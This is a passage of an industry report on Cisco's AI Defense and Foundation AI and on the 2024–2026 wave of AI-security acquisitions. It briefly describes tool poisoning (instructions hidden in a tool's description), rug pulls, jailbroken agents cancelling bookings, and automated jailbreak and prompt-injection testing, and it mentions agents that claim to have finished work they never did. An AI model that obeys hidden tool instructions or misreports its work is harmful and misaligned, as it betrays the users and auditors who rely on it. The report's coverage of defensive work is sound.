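Cisco's additions since late 2025 have mostly concerned agents, which can use tools and take actions. If someone jailbreaks the airline's chatbot, it may give an embarrassing answer, but a jailbroken agent with access to the booking system could cancel flights.

Schwartz describes two of the new risks. In *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool, such as a weather service, and the agent reads them when it looks up how to use the tool. In a *rug pull*, the owner of a harmless tool waits until a company has approved it and then changes what it does. Cisco's response includes scanning the servers that offer tools to agents, and gateways that check the traffic between agents, models and tools. A gateway also partly solves the problem of encrypted traffic, which Gillis had left open in 2024, because it can read the requests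 that agents send through it. But someone has to connect the agent to the gateway first, and Cisco's position in the network was supposed to make that step unnecessary.

Cisco (2026) announced a broader expansion of its security products for agents on 10 February. Six weeks later, Cisco (2026) introduced identities for agents and controls on what each agent may access. An identity lets a security team see which agent took an action and withdraw that agent's access without shutting down the others.

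AI Defense's standard red-teaming runs a fixed range of common attacks. It also has a newer, adaptive mode that lets the customer describe a concern in plain language, such as "the agent must never issue a refund above $500". The software then studies the target, plans attacks and revises them based on the target's answers. On 9 November 2026, Chang and Varakantam announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, would help devise these attacks. Cisco had already worked with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, while testing its own defences, according to its *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026).

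A model that is good at planning attacks could obviously be misused, and Cisco has put several limits on it:

- Customers may test only systems that they have permission to test.
- Each test has a named operator and leaves a full audit trail.
- Customers choose the target and the objective but cannot give Mythos instructions directly.

Cisco also runs the model in a closed environment and controls what the model can reach, Cisco executive DJ Sampath told Narcisi (2026) in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*. When Cisco announced the feature, it was "coming soon" for selected businesses, with no firm date for anyone else. Chang and Varakantam did not say how many more weaknesses Mythos finds than the existing system.

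### Foundation AI

On 28 April 2025, Cisco (2025) introduced Foundation AI, a research group that mainly works on using AI for security, whereas AI Defense protects AI systems. Cisco described the group's members as experts who had joined through the Robust Intelligence acquisition. Mick Baccio, who came to the group from Splunk, told IT Brew (2025) that Cisco had combined the startup with an existing cybersecurity research team.

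The group's first release was Foundation-Sec-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) explain that they trained Meta's Llama 3.1-8B further on text about security. They collected more than 4 terabytes of web data and discarded nearly all of it, keeping about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

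Foundation-Sec-8B improved most clearly at matching a description of a software flaw to the type of mistake that caused it. It got 72.0% right, compared with 63.0% for the original Llama and 70.9% for a Llama model almost nine times its size. The extra training didn't change the score on one set of security questions, slightly lowered the score on another, and lowered the general knowledge score by 2.4 points.

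Cisco's announcement called this release a reasoning model, but the reasoning version didn't come out until January 2026. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that it matches a 70-billion-parameter Llama on security tests. Another version now runs a feature of Cisco Identity Intelligence. Cisco's *Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning* describes that feature as the first customer feature in any Cisco product to rely entirely on a model the company built.

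Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026), in *Antares*, trained a second family of small models for a narrower purpose, searching a software project for the files that contain a given type of flaw. They tested the models on 500 tasks using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls if a model misses flawed files or flags sound ones. The largest Antares model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.223. In slides from August, Cisco (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.229, and that running all 500 tasks cost about $1 with Antares and $141 with GPT-5.5. Both scores are low, so a person would still have to check the results, but at Antares's price a company could scan its code every day. Cisco released the two smaller models and withheld the largest because of the risk of misuse.

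On 2 December 2026, Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, released a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out security work. It has 1,294 challenges. 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the breakdown and the leading scores among 28 models:

| Type of work | Challenges | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 850 | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
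| Breaking into live test systems | 229 | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating intrusions | 37 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repairing real flaws | 178 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

Ten of the models have no results for offensive work, in eight cases because their providers refuse such tasks or don't serve them. Those ten have seven of the eight best investigation scores, so providers can evidently restrict attacks and still offer strong defensive tools. The repair scores are less certain because another language model judges whether each repair worked. Ashish Goel, a Stanford professor quoted by Cisco, praises the company as a maintainer independent of model developers. Cisco is only partly independent, since it develops its own security models and is adding one of Anthropic's to AI Defense.

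### The founders and the customers

Singer became Cisco's vice-president of AI and security and the first head of Foundation AI, according to Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025). He was still a vice-president in January 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him on the group's new releases. Amin Karbasi, formerly the startup's chief scientist, has since taken over the group, according to his home page, *Amin Karbasi*. It is unclear whether Singer is still at Cisco. Oshiba joined as a director of engineering for AI in September 2024, according to the company directory The Org. His undated Gold House biography says he leads Cisco's "AI organization", which sounds like a promotion but may loosely describe the same job.

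AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers by November 2026, according to Narcisi. Robust Intelligence had dozens in 2021, so Cisco's sales force has probably helped considerably. The figure doesn't show how many customers use the product widely, or how many got it as part of a larger contract. No revenue figure for AI Defense appears to be public.

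## Established security companies buy the AI-security startups, 2024 to 2026

Several of Cisco's largest competitors now sell products similar to Cisco's AI Defense, and they also got much of the technology by buying startups. AIM Research's *Why Cisco Acquired Robust Intelligence*, written soon after the announcement in 2024, called Cisco "one of the first major players to move into AI security" and expected others to follow. Cisco may not have been the first, since small purchases often attract little notice. Cisco's list of acquisitions includes an earlier AI company, Armorblox, in 2023, but Armorblox used language models to improve security and did not protect the models themselves.

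The next big purchase came eight months later. Momentum Cyber (2026), a firm that advises on security deals, counted ten AI-security acquisitions in 2025. It counted roughly 400 cybersecurity deals in total that year, according to Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026).

| Buyer | Startup | Announced | What the startup did | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
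| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Tested models and filtered their inputs and outputs | About $400 million (reported) |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Secured AI models and applications | About $500 million (reported) |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | Controlled employees' use of AI tools | About $180 million (filing) |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | Secured companies' use of AI | No confirmed price |
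| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | Filtered prompts | About $223 million (filing) |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 2025 | Guardrails | About $180 million (reported) |
| Check Point | Lakera | 2025 | Guardrails and research on prompt injection | No confirmed price |
| Snyk | Invariant Labs | 2025 | Protected agents' connections to tools | No confirmed price |
| Proofpoint | Acuvity | 2026 | Managed the security of agents | No confirmed price |
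| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Open-source tests for AI applications | No confirmed price |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Completed May 2026 | Gateway for agents' traffic | No confirmed price |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | August 2026 | AI security and compliance | No confirmed price |
| Fortinet | Virtue AI | August 2026 | Tested and protected AI systems | No confirmed price |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | November 2026 | Recorded and explained agents' actions | About $400 million (reported) |
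| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | November 2026 | Automated red-teaming | About $95 million (reported) |

Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and CrowdStrike have confirmed their deals in announcements or filings. The evidence for some others is weaker. The entries for CalypsoAI, Lakera, Invariant Labs and Acuvity come from *The AI Agent Security Acquisition Wave* (2026), an article by the developer of a rival open-source product. Software Strategies Blog dates the CalypsoAI deal to January 2026 instead of 2025. SecurityInfoWatch reported Fortinet's purchase of Virtue AI in *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026).

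Some of the buyers are not security companies. Anaconda, which supplies software to people who build AI, bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes models, bought Promptfoo in March, according to the trade news site ChannelPulse (2026). In October, Anthropic bought Opaque Systems (Kovacs, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, 2026). Opaque uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works with it, which is a different business from testing or filtering a model.

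### Reported prices and filed prices

The two filed prices help explain why Cisco's accounts show so much less than $400 million. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) reports that the Israeli newspaper Globes valued Prompt Security at $250 million to $300 million before SentinelOne completed its deal. SentinelOne's filing, summarised in *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025), puts the price at about $180 million in cash and shares, which is 28% to 40% below Globes's valuation.

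Pay that depends on staff staying is the most likely explanation for Cisco's gap, and CrowdStrike's quarterly report gives an example. CrowdStrike paid $212.1 million in cash for Pangea, net of the cash Pangea held, and added $10.6 million for awards that employees had earned before the sale. Some employees also exchanged Pangea shares for CrowdStrike shares that they will receive only if they stay, and CrowdStrike leaves those shares out of the price. The other reported prices in the table may include similar payments.

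Cisco valued the technology of Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor at $93 million. CrowdStrike attributed only $13.2 million, or 6% of the price it paid for Pangea, to Pangea's technology. Nearly all the rest was goodwill, which CrowdStrike attributed mainly to Pangea's staff, expected growth and the benefits of combining the businesses. These valuations involve considerable judgement, but they suggest that Cisco's purchase depended much less on staff and future sales.

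### Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI

Palo Alto Networks is the closest comparison with Cisco, because it makes firewalls and already handles much of its customers' traffic. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced the purchase of Protect AI on 28 April 2025 and launched Prisma AIRS, its platform for securing AI, the same day. It must therefore have been building its own product before it owned the startup. Cisco seems to have done much the same with AI Defense.

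Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI to widen its coverage. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) described the aim as securing the layers of an AI application, including its models, agents, tools and infrastructure. A firewall company knows more about traffic than about what is inside a model. A bank that downloads an open model, for example, may want to check the file for hidden malicious code before anyone runs it.

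Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its acquisition of Protect AI on 22 July. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*, the combined product covers model scanning, red-teaming, protection of running applications, agent security and "posture management" (finding risky settings and gaps in protection). It is broadly similar to Cisco's AI Defense. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became vice-president of product for Prisma AIRS, according to DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI*. Singer similarly took a senior post at Cisco.

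### CrowdStrike's three purchases

CrowdStrike's Falcon platform grew out of protecting laptops and servers, and it lacked a way to check what people and software send to AI models. On 16 September 2025, CrowdStrike announced its acquisition of Pangea to supply this "prompt-layer protection" (CrowdStrike, 2025), and built a product called AI Detection and Response around that technology. The acquisition gave CrowdStrike roughly the guardrail half of what Robust Intelligence had sold.

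CrowdStrike still had no comparable testing product when it announced in November 2026 that it would buy Dreadnode and Fiddler (CrowdStrike, 2026). Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and ranks the weaknesses by severity. It also checks the servers that connect an agent to its tools (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

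Fiddler deals with a problem that neither tests nor filters handle well. An agent can have a valid login and use only approved tools, yet still make bad decisions or claim to have finished work it never did (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). No attacker is involved, so a filter that looks for hostile prompts would find nothing. Fiddler traces the agent's steps so that developers can see where it went wrong and auditors have a record. It also has its own filter, which it says adds less than 80 milliseconds to a request. CrowdStrike will therefore own two products that screen prompts, and will have to merge them or explain the difference to customers.

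CrowdStrike plans to turn Fiddler into a product called Falcon Observe and add Dreadnode's technology to Falcon Guardian, its existing product for protecting agents. It expected to complete both deals and release both products by the end of January 2027. Cisco acquired testing and filtering together in 2024, whereas CrowdStrike needed two purchases more than a year apart to get both. But CrowdStrike could choose its later purchases after companies had begun using agents widely, while Cisco had to make more acquisitions.

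### What Cisco bought in 2026

Cisco announced three more purchases in ten weeks and listed no price for any of them:

- **Galileo, 9 April.** Its software records and evaluates what AI systems do, so that engineers can find and fix faults.
- **Astrix Security, 4 May.** It protects the accounts, keys and permissions that AI agents use.
- **WideField Security, 18 June.** It combines information about the identities and activity of people, machines and agents, and Cisco plans to build it into Splunk.

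Cisco acquired WideField in much the same way as Robust Intelligence. Cisco's venture arm invested in March 2026, three months before the purchase, and Cisco's product chief, Jeetu Patel, sat on the startup's board, according to *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap* (Kovar, 2026).

Kamal Hathi, who runs Splunk for Cisco, explained the WideField purchase by writing that companies must now worry about "authorized entities taking unsafe actions in the wrong context" as well as unauthorised access. For example, a guardrail can check whether a message to an airline's booking agent looks hostile. But to decide whether the agent should be cancelling 300 bookings in a minute, the airline also needs information that Robust Intelligence's tests and filters did not supply: which agent it is, who authorised it and what it normally does.

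Lane Irvine of Long View Systems, a Cisco reseller, told Kovar that "there was a gap that Cisco had there." The gap was only partial, since Cisco had bought Oort, an identity-protection company, in 2023 and had introduced identities for agents six weeks before it announced the Astrix deal. Irvine also said he was not seeing much demand yet, except perhaps from customers with high security needs.

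Galileo differs slightly because Cisco says it makes AI more reliable as well as safer. Reliability was much of what Expedia wanted from Robust Intelligence in 2020, so by buying Galileo, Cisco has in a sense returned to part of the startup's original business.

Cisco's competitors were filling the same gap, so the 2026 purchases don't show that Cisco chose badly in 2024, when agents were much less common. CrowdStrike bought the identity company SGNL for $740 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of CyberArk, a much larger identity company, for about $25 billion in February. In May, Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, whose gateway monitors and controls agents.

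### One large supplier or several specialists

Large suppliers argue that their customers want fewer products to manage. Palo Alto Networks says in a quarterly report that replacing "disparate point products" with platforms is a key part of its strategy. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) agrees that dozens of separate tools are expensive and hard to connect. *The AI Agent Security Acquisition Wave*, whose author builds a competing product, accepts that the security chief of a 3,000-person company does not want 14 tools for AI security. This concession carries some weight because it goes against his interest. He also estimates that a large company needs 18 months to build a specialist team and 18 weeks to buy one, though those figures look like guesses.

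Buyers may still refuse a weaker product from a familiar supplier. Krista Case of The Futurum Group welcomed the Cisco deal, partly because so many companies already use Cisco's products. But Futurum's survey found that network-security buyers considered new suppliers mainly to get better at preventing and responding to attacks. Futurum discloses that it works with many of the technology companies it writes about. PitchBook notes that the 14 listed security companies it follows earned only 18% of the industry's revenue in 2023, so customers were spreading their money widely.

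The sellers of the startups usually stress the buyer's reach. Singer made that case for Cisco, Swanson cited Palo Alto Networks' "global reach", and a statement in SentinelOne's announcement of the Prompt Security deal pointed to the buyer's sales channel and customers. Palo Alto Networks has 75,000 customers to sell to, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*. So far the effect has been modest. In early 2026, Eberly's *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2* reported that the company's Prisma AIRS had more than tripled its customers in one quarter, to just over 100. That is little more than one in a thousand of the company's customers. Cisco had 400 to 500 customers for AI Defense in late 2026, but Prisma AIRS may have grown considerably by then.

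AIM Research made the opposite case in 2024, arguing that companies with serious AI-security needs might prefer a specialist, that Cisco was too large to keep up with AI, and that many of the threats were still theoretical. It also cited Cisco's failed cloud venture, Intercloud. The doubts about demand look much weaker now that many competitors have paid for similar startups. Cisco also announced AI Defense within five months of announcing the deal, which is evidence against the claim that it was too large to keep up. Without public tests, it is harder to judge whether a specialist would have built a better filter.

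Software Strategies Blog writes that Protect AI's plans now depend on Palo Alto Networks' strategy rather than on the startup's original customers. *The AI Agent Security Acquisition Wave* predicts that engineers will spend about a year connecting an acquired product to the buyer's other software, while improvements to the product itself slow down, prices change and documentation goes out of date. It recommends open-source software because customers can keep using and modifying the released code whoever buys the company. It gives no data on how often acquired products decline, and it acknowledges that open-source projects tend to have small teams and limited support.

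With consolidation, companies that sell protection also do more of the testing. Such a company gains when its tests find faults that its filter can fix, and loses when they find attacks that the filter misses. Robust Intelligence had this conflict before Cisco bought it, because it sold both testing and protection. Dreadnode's position will change more, because CrowdStrike intends to use Dreadnode's test results to recommend security improvements through Falcon Guardian. None of this shows that anyone has skewed a test. Companies also have a good technical reason to combine testing and protection, since successful attacks are useful examples for improving a filter. A customer could have a different company test the application once the filter is in place.

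OpenAI's deal for Promptfoo creates a related problem, since a model maker would control a popular tool for testing its own models and its competitors'. Promptfoo's code is public, so outsiders can still inspect the tests and continue from an older version if they dislike the changes.

### Who is still independent

Software Strategies Blog identified Noma Security, WitnessAI, Zenity and TrojAI as leading AI-security startups in March 2026, based on scores from the research firm CB Insights. Its November update mentions a sale of none of the four, but it does mention that Oasis Security, which manages the identities of agents and other software, had sold itself to the data-security company Cyera for $1 billion. Noma had raised $132 million by March and WitnessAI more than $85 million, compared with the $44 million that Robust Intelligence announced before its sale to Cisco. Noma and WitnessAI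 can stay independent longer with the extra money, but their investors will expect a higher price if they sell.

*The AI Agent Security Acquisition Wave* lists several open-source alternatives, including Meta's LlamaFirewall, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, the Linux Foundation's agentgateway and the author's own Pipelock. Meta and Nvidia are large companies whose main business isn't security. The author expects large suppliers to win most business customers, and open-source tools to appeal to companies with strong engineering teams or systems cut off from the internet. He thinks mid-sized startups will be acquired quickly and specialised tools like his will stay independent longest.

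New specialists are also still raising money. Momentum Cyber counted 144 investments in AI-security companies in 2025, more than 14 times the number of acquisitions, although some companies may have raised more than once.
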